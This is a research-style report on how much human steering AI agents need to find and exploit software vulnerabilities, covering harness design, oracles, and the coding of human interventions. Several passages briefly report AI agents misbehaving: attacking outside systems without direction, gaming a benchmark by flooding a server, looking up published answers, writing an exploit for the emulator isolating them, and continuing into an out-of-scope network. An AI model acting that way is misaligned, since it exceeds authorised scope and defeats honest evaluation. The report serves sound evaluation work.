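# Measuring AI Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation with Minimal Human Steering

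## What an agentic harness is and where humans steer it

Large language models can find previously unknown security flaws in software and write inputs that prove those flaws are real. They do this inside an agentic harness, a program that lets the model run commands, read the results and try again. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026), a survey drawing on more than 50,000 sources, found that by November 2026 such systems had discovered and confirmed vulnerabilities in real software with no human intervention during the task.

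"No human intervention" can describe very different amounts of human work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes engineers at the AI company Anthropic, with no formal security training, who asked the company's model for a serious flaw in the evening and woke up to a working exploit. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, seven finalist teams also did not intervene while their systems worked for about 143 hours. But *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) documents that those teams had built their systems in great detail for that one competition. (Both surveys are called *SoK*, short for "systematization of knowledge", which is a genre of security paper.) Anyone who runs or judges such an evaluation needs to know what the people did as well as what the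 model did.

### Flaws, proofs and exploits

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit or trigger to do harm. The *vulnerability* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists more than a dozen similar definitions.

A program that reads address cards might set aside 16 bytes for each name, then copy in the whole name from the file without checking its length. A 40-byte name would overwrite 24 bytes of adjacent memory. This is a buffer overflow, a type of memory-safety error. According to the *Secure by Design Alert* by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, a buffer overflow can corrupt data, expose secrets, cause a crash, or let an attacker run their own code.

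The missing length check is the vulnerability. The card with the long name is a proof of vulnerability, which Lbath and colleagues define as an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real. The AI Cyber Challenge used a narrower definition, an input that triggers abnormal execution such as a crash. An exploit uses the flaw to do something the software should forbid, such as running an outsider's commands. Every working exploit is also a proof of vulnerability, but many proofs never become exploits. For example, Carlini and colleagues report a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg that crashes the program but that they thought would be hard to turn into a working exploit. They therefore grade crashes in their internal tests on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program's execution. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes on the two lowest tiers and reached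 the top tier on ten targets, so a headline count of "proved" flaws can be far higher than a count of "exploited" flaws for the same model.

An oracle is an automatic check of whether a claimed flaw or exploit is real. AddressSanitizer is already a good oracle for the address-card program, because it adds run-time checks to a program and reports writes outside the buffer. Carlini and colleagues consider it a perfect separator of real bugs from hallucinated ones, and all 112 bugs they had sent to the makers of the Firefox browser from an earlier model proved genuine. That record shows a lack of false alarms but doesn't measure how many bugs the tool misses, and CISA warns that run-time checkers of this type detect many memory errors but not all. AddressSanitizer also wouldn't detect a login page that admits the wrong user, because that flaw doesn't corrupt memory.

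Oracles can also accept invalid solutions. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested agents on CVE-Bench, a benchmark whose oracle checks for a particular effect on a server, such as the server ceasing to respond. OpenAI's GPT-4o passed one task by flooding the server with data instead of exploiting the flaw the task was meant to test. The oracle correctly confirmed the effect but could not determine its cause. CAISI caught the problem by having a language model scan the transcripts and people review what it flagged.

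### Zero-days and why evaluators use them

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers when someone finds it. An N-day is already public, usually with a patch available, but still present on systems that nobody has updated. Definitions of zero-day vary. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from the vulnerability disclosure coordinator CERT/CC, lists three meanings of "zero day vulnerability": neither the vendor nor the public knows of it, the public learns of it before the vendor does, or the public learns of it before a fix exists. Under the third meaning, a flaw could be public for months and still count as a zero-day.

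The distinction matters because evaluators turned to zero-days largely to avoid public information. Mythos Preview had nearly saturated Anthropic's older benchmarks, and benchmarks that replay known flaws cannot easily separate skill from memory, since the solutions may have been in the training data. CAISI also found two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, looking up published walkthroughs of hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and submitting the answers. Cutting the internet connection stops the lookups but doesn't remove solutions from the training data. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge instead wrote most of their 63 flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones. Because they knew what the flaws were, they could count how many each system missed. A model cannot have memorised a real zero-day that nobody had found, and discovering one gets something fixed, but nobody knows how many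 other flaws the model overlooked. Lbath and colleagues therefore grade systems on precision, the share of delivered findings that prove correct.

### The parts of a harness

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) began with one staff member's complaint that everyone at a machine-learning conference explained "harness" and "scaffold" differently. The glossary records a narrow usage, in which the harness is the code that calls the model, carries out its requests and decides when to stop, and the scaffold is the layer of instructions, tool descriptions and rules for the model's memory. In the broad usage, the harness is everything except the model.

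Laboratories and evaluators don't agree on terms either. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses "harness" for the core loop and execution logic of the company's coding agent. The evaluation organisation METR uses "scaffold", and a 2026 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, uses "scaffolding software". *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) defines a harness as the scaffold that issues tools, manages context and decides when to stop.

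This report uses "harness" in the broad sense from here on. The narrow distinction is useful to people who train models, but it matters little to an evaluator, because any component outside the model may contain human knowledge. The word also appears in two other terms. An evaluation harness runs the tests and grades them. A fuzzing harness is a small program that feeds inputs to one entry point of a piece of software. *PatchIsland* (2026) means a fuzzing harness when it defines a proof of vulnerability as an input that triggers the flaw "under the given harness".

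The model takes in text and outputs text. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can request commands but not run them. At minimum, the harness runs the model in a loop. It sends the model the instruction, carries out whatever action the model requests, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. ReAct, one of the harnesses in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), is little more than that loop.

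The agent acts through tools, which for security work typically include a command line (the shell), a file editor and a debugger, which pauses a running program so that the agent can inspect its memory. The tools run in an isolated environment, often a container that holds the target and its source code and has no connection to other systems. The model's only input is its context, the text that fits into one call, so on a long run the harness has to select what to keep there and store the rest elsewhere for later retrieval.

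Some harnesses add sub-agents, which are extra model instances with their own tasks. At every step in METR's Triframe, one sub-agent advises on strategy, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The harness executes only the highest-rated one. In a checking step, an oracle or another agent tests a claimed finding before a harness delivers it.

Finally, a harness has a budget and a rule for stopping. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 eight million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt and GPT-5 sixteen million, and inserted messages showing the agent how many it had left. The AI Cyber Challenge limited each team to $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of model use.

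Commercial harnesses are often designed for use with a person present. When METR ran GPT-5 unattended inside Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the agent ended many runs by offering further help, even though there was no user. METR suspects that the lack of dialogue may move the model away from the conditions it was trained for.

### One run from instruction to report

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on the address-card program. The evaluator compiles it with AddressSanitizer, puts it in a container with its source code, and gives the agent a single instruction, to find a security flaw in the program. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview little more than this to start.

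The harness passes the instruction to the model together with a description of the tools. The model issues a command to list the files, and the harness runs it and returns the output. Some turns later, the model has read the routine that copies names and noted that the program may not check their length. To test this, it makes a card with an overlong name and runs the program on it. The program might reject the card because a different routine limits the file size. The model then has to work out whether its hypothesis or its test was wrong, which can take many turns.

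If AddressSanitizer detects a write outside the buffer, the model writes a report that names the faulty routine, includes the card and explains how to reproduce the crash. A new agent that took no part in the earlier work then tries to confirm the report. The run can also end when the model states that the program has no flaw, or when it runs out of budget without an answer.

### Where people contribute

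The evaluator in that example wrote one instruction and then did nothing, yet had already made several choices that affected the result. People can contribute at ten points:

- Choosing the target. This is normally a human decision, though in July 2026 agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked outside systems that no person had directed them to, as Lbath and colleagues recount.
- Preparing the environment. Somebody has to get the target to compile and run, and to install the oracle. The AI Cyber Challenge left five projects out of its scoring because they had no fuzzing harnesses.
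- Writing the prompt, which can name a bare target or give the exact location of a flaw.
- Building the harness, and deciding how much security knowledge goes into it.
- Giving hints while the agent works.
- Approving actions, for instance by clicking before each command runs.
- Rescuing a stuck run, by restarting a broken tool or telling the agent to abandon a dead end.
- Deciding when to stop. METR quadrupled one budget to 32 million tokens to see whether the agent had simply run out; the result barely moved.
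- Checking the result. Anthropic hired security contractors to validate bug reports by hand before sending them to maintainers.
- Choosing what to publish. Carlini and colleagues describe three zero-day discoveries at length out of thousands of findings, in part because more than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet.

Human steering is any human input after the first instruction that changes what the model does next. Each recorded human input during a run is an intervention. Hints and rescues are steering. A response to an approval request is steering when the person refuses the request or redirects the model.

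Starting information is what the agent is told before it begins, and built-in guidance is human knowledge written into the harness beforehand. For example, several teams in the AI Cyber Challenge gave their systems prepared lists of the program operations where flaws tend to occur. Such a list can help the agent as much as many hints given during the run, but it will not appear in the log as an intervention.

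### Automation and autonomy

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) borrows a distinction from robotics between automated systems, which execute tasks their designers defined in advance, and autonomous ones, which adapt and choose in situations their designers did not program for. A fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on millions of generated inputs to find ones that crash it, can run unattended for weeks. It is automated but not autonomous, because it does not assess which routines look suspicious.

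The AI Cyber Challenge shows why an evaluator needs both terms. Teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them, so every finalist would score zero on a count of interventions. Yet the systems worked very differently. BugBuster searched for flaws with conventional fuzzing and program analysis, and used language models for supporting tasks such as generating starting inputs. Buttercup's developers divided the work into fixed subtasks and used a model only where traditional tools fell short. RoboDuck left as much as possible to the model, from spotting a candidate flaw to repairing it. Zhang and colleagues list Buttercup above RoboDuck in the final ranking, so giving the model more decisions did not guarantee a better score.

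Mayoral-Vilches applied the distinction to XBOW, a company that advertised a "fully autonomous" security tester. People had designed its prompts, integrated its tools and guided its decision logic, and a security team reviewed its findings before they went to HackerOne, a platform that pays for bug reports. He concluded that the system was semi-autonomous and that full autonomy was still an aspiration. The second conclusion is now dated, given what the agents at OpenAI did a year later, but his list of hidden human work still holds.

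Mayoral-Vilches counts any point at which a person can veto a result as human participation, even if the review happens after the fact. Lbath and colleagues grade autonomy by the part of the task left to the human, and they don't lower the grade for checking afterwards, because checking is how anyone measures correctness. Their rule is more workable, since otherwise no system could be both verified and autonomous, but it works only if reviewers report what they rejected. Lbath and colleagues credit XBOW with working unaided based on 886 closed HackerOne reports, 72% of which the receiving companies judged genuine. XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before submission, so the 72% reflects the work of both the agent and its reviewers.

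## Choosing the harness and describing what is built into it

An evaluator chooses a harness before the first run, and the human knowledge built into it helps every agent that uses it. Published systems differ widely in how much of this knowledge they contain. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a plain loop and a one-paragraph request, while OpenAI sent its agents through a sequence of specialised stages. The security engineer Niels Provos stepped in by hand when his workflow failed, then rewrote it to need less help. All three describe long stretches of work without human steering, but they are not equally good evidence of what a model can do alone.

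### The minimal loop

Carlini and colleagues reused a harness from their earlier vulnerability searches, so it wasn't designed around Mythos Preview. The harness runs Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, in an isolated container. Each run starts with a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability, then proceeds much like the run on the address-card program.

A few additions turn this loop into a search of a whole project. The model first scores every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that parses raw data from the internet or checks logins gets a 5. The harness then starts one agent per file, beginning with the highest-scoring files. Without this division, parallel agents might find the same bug hundreds of times. A final agent judges whether each reported bug is "real and interesting", which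 filters out bugs that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

Adapting the harness to a new task took little work. For the operating system FreeBSD, the team added a request for exploits so that staff could submit the most severe bugs. After several hours and hundreds of files, the agent produced a working exploit for a 17-year-old flaw. For closed-source software, the team had the model reconstruct approximate source code from the compiled program and gave both the reconstruction and the original program to the same loop.

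The main argument for this design is that a reader can understand nearly all of the human contribution in a few minutes. As summarised, the prompt doesn't specify a file, type of flaw or technique, so a success is mostly evidence about the model. The exact wording still matters, because a ranking prompt with an instruction to favour code that parses internet data contains more security knowledge than one that only asks for a ranking.

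The design depends heavily on the model and on repetition. On OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Carlini and colleagues needed a thousand runs, for under $20,000 in total, to find one serious flaw and several dozen lesser ones. Nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. An evaluator who reports that each agent received one instruction should also report that a thousand agents received it. A weaker model may need help that the loop doesn't provide. An independent research company got Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, to exploit the same FreeBSD flaw, but only with human guidance.

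Even with this harness, some published results include later human work. Mythos Preview found flaws in several web browsers and built the first exploits for them on its own. Staff then worked with the model to make those exploits more severe, in one case extending the attack from a web page to the operating system. Evaluators should report the first and final exploits separately, because only the first are evidence of autonomous work.

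An experiment can use even less software. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* describes how Heelan found a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, using OpenAI's o3 model with no harness or tools. But he had been auditing that part of the kernel himself, and had planned to use the bugs he had already found there as a quick benchmark. Since o3 had no tools, it could read only the code he supplied. Without a harness, he had to choose where to look, and that choice gave the model starting information.

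### The staged pipeline

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) presents an autonomous pipeline for finding, exploiting and patching vulnerabilities. In one run on the Linux kernel with OpenAI's cyber model, the pipeline validated and generated patches for 948 local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account take full administrator control (root access). The run cost $1.2 million in API usage.

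The work passed through five kinds of agent:

- Scout agents chose the code worth auditing. By the account in OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), they narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel.
- Analyst agents read that code and flagged suspicious logic.
- Validation agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer.
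- Exploit agents tried to gain root access on ordinary Linux distributions, with standard defences such as randomised memory addresses switched on.
- Patching agents drafted repairs.

*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) reports 1,724 reproduced flaws, so the pipeline proved 55% of them (948) by privilege escalation. The pipeline also reproduced the other 776, so they are not false alarms. For some of these, agents built exploits that leak information instead. OpenNET counts 291 such exploits, while *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* (Fikar) counts 219.

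The total also depends on the test environment. OpenNET reports that only 21 of the privilege escalation exploits worked in the hardened set-up of kernelCTF, Google's competition for kernel exploits. The choice to use ordinary distributions for the main test belongs in a description of the harness as much as the prompts do.

Pipelines suit large targets because each agent gets a narrow task and many can work at once. *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες* (Amprazis, 2026) reports a running time of about 30 hours. Pipelines also suit measurement because an evaluator can count what enters and leaves each stage. If a pipeline delivers few exploits, the evaluator can use those counts to tell whether the analysts flagged too little or the exploit agents failed.

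However, a fixed sequence makes an early mistake hard to undo. If the scouts reject a file that contains a flaw, no analyst reads that file, and in this run the scouts left out 93% of the kernel. A fixed sequence can also lead agents to do work that nobody intended. OpenNET describes an agent whose attempts to exploit a kernel flaw kept crashing. The agent traced the crashes to a bug in QEMU, the emulator that isolated the test environment, and added that bug to its report. At the next stage, an agent wrote an exploit for QEMU as well. Such an exploit could let an agent escape its test environment, so a pipeline needs a rule for handling flaws found in its own infrastructure.

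People worked mainly at the start and end of this run. OpenAI's staff chose the kernel as the target and designed the stages. OpenNET reports that a person then checked every exploit and every patch. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) quotes the news site Axios as saying that human researchers reviewed the findings before reporting them to the kernel's maintainers. OpenNET places the project within a wider programme, which OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes as pairing AI-assisted research with expert human review. The maintainers then decide whether to accept each patch, and Amprazis reports that 61 of the flaws were closed by 6 November.

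As with XBOW's bug reports, an evaluator would need to know whether 948 is the count before or after human review, and how many findings the reviewers rejected. The total is also not a count of zero-days, because people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*).

OpenAI's total also cannot show that pipelines are better than minimal loops. Carlini and colleagues ran several thousand scans of the Linux kernel with their simple harness and report nearly a dozen successful exploits that chain several flaws together. The two results are hard to compare because OpenAI used a different model seven months later and counted individual flaws instead of chains.

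### The workflow refined by hand

Provos had a personal reason to test the OpenBSD result because he had added the faulty code himself in 1998, as he explains in an article for APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. He wanted to know whether models that anyone could buy, run in a good enough harness, would also find the flaw.

He built the harness on IronCurtain, his own open-source framework. It defines the work as a finite-state machine, a set of named states with rules for moving between them. A specialised agent handles each state, and an agent called the orchestrator decides which one to start next. The orchestrator never reads the target's code. It works from a journal that agents can add to but not delete from. Each agent starts with an empty context and catches up by reading the journal and other saved files.

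In the first test, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 mapped the code, and the workflow identified the flaw. But the container could not start an OpenBSD virtual machine, so the agent relied on reading code and delivered a report without a proof. Provos says that his prompts and journal-keeping were not yet good enough to keep the system on track. He then switched to Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and steered it himself. The model first tested the faulty function in isolation, then reproduced the crash on a complete OpenBSD system.

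Provos used that experience to improve the workflow's prompts and journal-keeping. He also added three levels of testing: a single function, several components together, and the full system. The agents move up these levels as far as a flaw requires. He writes that after these changes the workflow "ran the next investigations without manual steering". It found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects.

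Provos himself reports exceptions. In a media framework, the workflow found a flaw and confirmed it in a partial test, but the full test needed "some human guidance" because environments with limited memory had hidden the problem. In another project, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found and confirmed a flaw, but Provos assessed its severity himself, with help from the stronger Opus 4.7.

Bishop Fox's *Mythos Doesn't Deploy Itself*, by its chief executive, Vincent Liu, concludes from this account that people still stepped in "at decisive moments". Bishop Fox sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the view that AI tools need experts. Still, Liu takes his facts from Provos, and they support part of his argument. The help with the media framework was steering in a later run, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that later investigations needed none. Liu also counts the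 rescue of the first OpenBSD test as an intervention, but Provos was still developing the workflow then. The severity analysis came after the discovery, and the workflow was not built to do it. It would be most accurate to say that Provos's revised workflow discovered flaws without steering, and that he helped validate one and assess the severity of another.

The OpenBSD test also gave Provos's workflow an advantage that Mythos Preview did not have, because Anthropic had already published its result and Provos pointed the workflow at code he knew contained the flaw. The later discoveries are therefore stronger evidence than the replication.

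Correcting the harness is useful to anyone who needs to find many flaws, because one correction can improve every later run. It can also benefit several models. Provos moved from Anthropic's models to GLM 5.1 without changing the workflow, and he argues that the harness matters more than access to a restricted frontier model. But each correction adds human knowledge to the harness, and after enough revisions even the developer may struggle to list all the instructions it contains for an agent.

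### How steering moves into the harness

Suppose an agent testing the address-card program keeps typing long names into an entry form, which rejects them. The evaluator tells the agent to edit the card file directly and records one intervention. Before the next run, the evaluator adds that instruction to the prompt. The agent now edits the file from the start and finds the flaw. The evaluator records no interventions, even though the agent received the same help in both runs.

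Provos did something similar on a larger scale. This is legitimate, since people improve most tools by watching them fail. The revised harness can do more without a person present, which matters to a software maintainer with thousands of files to check, but it would be a mistake to attribute the improvement to the model.

Built-in guidance also varies in how useful it is on other targets. Advice to test a small component before the whole system could help with almost any program, while advice to check the length of names in card files helps with only one. An evaluator can distinguish the two kinds by running the harness on targets that its developers had not seen when they wrote it. If the guidance still helps there, the result is evidence about the harness in general; otherwise, the developers had partly solved the original task in advance.

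Human contributions can have a large effect on a published figure. Liu attributes a false-positive rate below 3% at Cisco to expert knowledge in the harness and human review of every finding.

Guidance can also pass from one organisation to another. A survey of security harnesses (ndurner, 2026) includes one that Visa has released for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Visa built it on lessons from Project Glasswing, the programme in which Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. Someone who runs that harness with a different model may never steer the agent, but the agent will still benefit from what people learned in Project Glasswing.

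### A checklist for built-in guidance

A good description of a harness lets another evaluator judge how much of the task people had already done. It should cover five things:

- Target-specific hints. Record every file, function, type of flaw or earlier bug that the prompt or the harness names. In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model selected 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those, with no human intervention after the initial prompt. That is evidence about exploitation, but it can't measure discovery, because the agent knew from the start that each flaw existed.
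- Fixed order of steps. Record which decisions the developers made in advance and which ones the model makes during the run. Include the rules for retrying a step, moving on and stopping. IronCurtain stores its workflows as plain text files, so a developer can publish the file itself.
- Custom tools. List the tools that people built for the task, and say what work each one saves. A program that generates valid address cards would spare the agent from working out the file format, for example.
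- Oracles. Say what each oracle confirms, and whether the agent can consult it during the run. An agent that gets an answer after every attempt can correct itself, while one whose work is graded only at the end cannot. Say also whether the check runs the program or asks a model for its opinion.
- Tuning on the same target. Name the targets that the developers used while they were changing the harness, and give the number of versions they tried. Fikar compares OpenAI's result with that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which found about a fifth as many privilege escalation flaws in the kernel. The later run was therefore probably not the company's first search of this target, and a full description would say whether anyone changed the pipeline in between.

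The table applies the checklist to the three harnesses.

| | Mythos Preview harness on FreeBSD | OpenAI's pipeline on Linux | Provos's revised workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-specific hints | None in the prompt as summarised; the model ranked the files | Scout agents, not people, selected the code | None described for the new projects |
| Fixed order of steps | Rank files, search each one, confirm reports | Scout, analyse, validate, exploit, patch | The orchestrator chooses the next agent within set rules |
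| Custom tools | Few; a general coding agent in a container | Virtual machines for reproducing flaws | A shared journal and three levels of testing |
| Oracles | A working exploit | Reproduction of the flaw, then root access | A test program that triggers the flaw |
| Tuning on the same target | Harness reused from earlier searches | An earlier model had probably searched the kernel too | Revised on OpenBSD, then run on other projects |

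The best protection against accidentally tuning the harness to the test targets is to freeze it before anyone chooses them. The evaluator numbers that version, stores its prompts and tool descriptions, and reports the version number with every result. If someone rewrites a prompt after a failed run, that creates a new version. A success with the new version on the same target is a development result. Testing whether the change works more widely requires a target that played no part in the rewrite.

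## Recording what people do before, during and after a run

Freezing a harness keeps the help that people gave in advance from changing. The help they give after the agent starts is harder to reconstruct, because decisive help can be a short chat message or an unrecorded restart. A good log lets someone who wasn't there grade the run roughly as an observer would have.

### What belongs in the log

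Before the run, the evaluator stores the harness version and the full starting information, notes who chose the target and who got it to compile, and logs the first prompt word for word. *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three*, by the security company Calif, describes an audit of FreeBSD that began in March 2026 with a single prompt to Claude Code. The prompt listed several kinds of network code to search, and added "any storage target or command processing layers they hand off to". More than 25 agents then searched the code and returned 39 confirmed findings, and the component they flagged as most dangerous was a storage target layer. Counting prompts and interventions would give one prompt and no interventions, but the wording shows that a person had already named the right area, along with many others. Calif publishes the exact prompts with each write-up in the series so that readers can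 judge the steering.

During the run, each log entry should record the time, the person's exact words, what the agent was doing, whether it had paused for an answer, and what it did next. The log should also include inputs without words, such as clicking an approval button, restarting a tool or increasing the budget.

Reconstructing what people did during a run can take a lot of material. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Twenty of their testers each had eight hours and could use Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers reconstructed their work from 277 model traces, containing 106,593 log records, and 20 screen recordings. Screen recordings can catch work that a chat log misses, for example when a tester tries something by hand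 and then tells the agent where to look.

After the run, the evaluator records who checked the findings, how long the checking took, and what the reviewers rejected or rewrote. The evaluator also records any requests people made about the final report. One tester in the study reminded the model to look for results from earlier in the session, and the model found several that its report had left out. If an evaluator scores the final report, a reminder like that raises the score even though the model had already made the discoveries.

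### Six types of intervention

Yu and colleagues sort interventions by what the person intends. The table gives their six types, with invented examples from a test of the address-card program. The last two columns come from the 1,131 interventions in their study.

| Type | What the person does | Example | Share of interventions | Agent then changed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Accepts a proposal or lets work continue | "Yes, run that test." | 17% | 16% |
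| Steer | Sets a target, method, priority or next step | "Edit the card file directly." | 48% | 45% |
| Check | Asks for information or verification | "Does it crash every time?" | 13% | 18% |
| Correct | Points out an error | "Your script crashed, not the program." | 4% | 20% |
| Inform | Supplies relevant facts | "The program also reads an older card format." | 17% | 26% |
| Constrain | Sets limits or stops the work | "Leave the other container alone." | 21% | 46% |

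One message can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. For example, "Edit the card file, but leave the other container alone" counts as both steer and constrain.

The "steer" type is narrower than human steering in general, because a fact or a correction can also change what the model does next. A person who picks an option from the agent's own list sometimes only confirms what the agent was about to do.

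The scheme also separates proactive interventions, where the person takes the initiative, from reactive ones, where the agent has paused and is waiting for a reply. Of all interventions, 54% were reactive. Reactive interventions specified a next step more often (53%) than they gave approval (27%). Proactive interventions set limits much more often than reactive ones (39% against 7%).

The split matters when comparing models because some models ask more questions than others. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, the most common reason (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A model that picks an approach without asking will produce a shorter log, even if it picks a bad one.

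The third code describes the agent's response. The coder compares the agent's direction before the intervention with its actions up to the next intervention or the end of the session:

- Continue: the agent stays on its path or resumes it. This followed 65% of interventions.
- Expand: the agent adds a substantial new direction and keeps the old one (4%).
- Redirect: the agent leaves its path for another (31%).

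In one case, a tester chose the model's suggestion to keep working on a flaw it had already found, and the model tried another technique on the same target. The labels for this action are "steer", "reactive" and "continue". Another tester, unprompted, told the model to go back to a different web application, and it did. This action is labeled "steer", "proactive" and "redirect".

This code describes what happened after an intervention but doesn't establish that the intervention caused it. If a person tells an agent to move on just before it would have abandoned a dead end anyway, the code is still "redirect". The coding window can also be too short. One tester selected an option the model had proposed, which happened to involve a network outside the authorised scope. The model later identified the network as out of scope but continued, relying on the earlier approval. An evaluator who looked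 only at the next few actions would miss this later effect of the tester's reply.

### How well two coders agree

Two security experts coded every intervention independently, and a third reviewed their disagreements before a majority vote. Yu and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

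A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders reached 0.889 for intervention type and 0.709 for the agent's response.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement is large for the response code because most responses are "continue". If both coders used the three labels in the final proportions, they would agree by chance about 52% of the time. A kappa of 0.709 would then mean that they agreed on about 86% of cases.

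Since a message can have several labels, the researchers calculated a separate yes-or-no kappa for each of the six types and averaged them to get the figure for type. The 40 corrections therefore count as much in the average as the 544 cases of steer.

Type is easier to code, probably because a coder can usually tell the intention from the message and what came before it. To code the response, the coder has to decide what counts as the agent's "path". An evaluator with limited time should have a second person code at least the responses.

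### A worked example: 44 prompts

Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026) publishes every prompt from a session on 29 March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 built a working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw that Carlini and colleagues had found. FreeBSD had published an advisory three days earlier, and Calif's first prompt linked to it, so the session tested whether the model could exploit an N-day but not whether it could discover a flaw.

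The table gives each prompt one label for its main purpose, along with its position in Calif's list so that anyone can check the labels.

| Purpose | Prompts | Count | Closest of the six types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment set-up | 1–4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 23, 32, 33, 40, 41 | 13 | Steer, check, constrain |
| Goal stated or restated | 5, 11, 17, 26, 28 | 5 | Steer |
| Fact supplied | 12 | 1 | Inform |
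| Prior example pointed to | 15 | 1 | Inform, steer |
| Method ordered | 13, 19–21 | 4 | Steer |
| Approach rejected | 14, 24, 25, 29 | 4 | Correct, constrain |
| Question about the technique | 16, 22 | 2 | Check |
| Encouragement to continue | 8, 18, 30 | 3 | Approve |
| Write-up, packaging and final checks | 27, 31, 34–39, 42–44 | 11 | Steer, check |

The first prompt is the initial instruction, so strictly there were 43 interventions. Excluding the set-up and write-up rows leaves 20 prompts that concern the exploit.

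Some of these choices are debatable. Prompts 23 and 41 ask why the test needs a particular service, and a second coder might call them technical questions. Prompts 34, 35, 36 and 38 in the last row ask for a tidier exploit or another test of it, which could count as exploit work. The remainder ranges from 20 to 26 depending on how these prompts are coded. An evaluator should publish the coded list with the total so that readers can see which choices produced it.

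The prompt rate also depends on whether it is measured against elapsed time or the model's working time. Calif says the session lasted about eight hours, the model worked for about four of them, and the human was away for much of the session. All 44 prompts come to about 5.5 per elapsed hour, or 11 per hour of model work. The 20 prompts about the exploit come to about 2.5 per elapsed hour, or 5 per hour of model work.

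The testers in the study by Yu and colleagues averaged about 57 interventions in eight hours, or 7 per hour. Individual totals ranged from 8 to 182, with a median of 44, the same as Calif's total. These totals cover different work. The researchers gave each tester a prepared attack machine and target network, so the testers' interventions include little that corresponds to Calif's set-up prompts. Without the 209 interventions made during reporting, the testers' average falls to about 46, compared with Calif's 20. This comparison is still rough because the testers were exploring an unfamiliar network, while Calif's operator was working on one flaw with a published description.

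A count also gives every prompt the same weight. Prompt 15 pointed the model to an earlier exploit, in a neighbouring folder, that had already achieved the kind of access Calif wanted. Much later, the operator asked for a write-up that readers who had never seen the earlier exploit could understand, which suggests that the final version borrowed from it. That prompt may have helped more than the three requests to continue combined.

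The four rejections also seem important. In two of them, the operator told the model that its plan relied on something a remote attacker couldn't do. The operator also had to state or restate the goal five times, at one point defining what "working" meant. An oracle that tested for the required access from outside the machine might have made several of those prompts unnecessary, though it would have required more human work before the run.

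Calif's list of prompts has no timestamps and leaves out the model's replies. An evaluator can use it to classify most prompts by type, but needs the whole transcript to tell reliably which prompts answered a question from the model and which redirected the model.

### Four ways to measure human input

**The number of interventions** is the easiest measure to record. It works best for comparisons within one harness and one kind of task, because it depends on how often the agent asks for input and whether the person writes one long message or five short ones. Anthropic reports that interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The success rate helps interpret the count, because a drop in interventions alone could mean that people had stopped paying attention.

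**Human minutes** include work that a count misses, such as an hour spent reading code before writing a one-line hint. They also show how much labour a result took. But measuring them requires a timesheet or screen recordings, and a fast expert will appear to contribute less than a slow beginner who gives the same advice.

The **share of actions** is the proportion of commands that the agent issued. It is easy to calculate from logs, but it is weak evidence of who was in charge. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports figures from the security company Gambit Security on a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies. Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands, but the attacker entered 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, an average of 32 per session, which is far from minimal steering.

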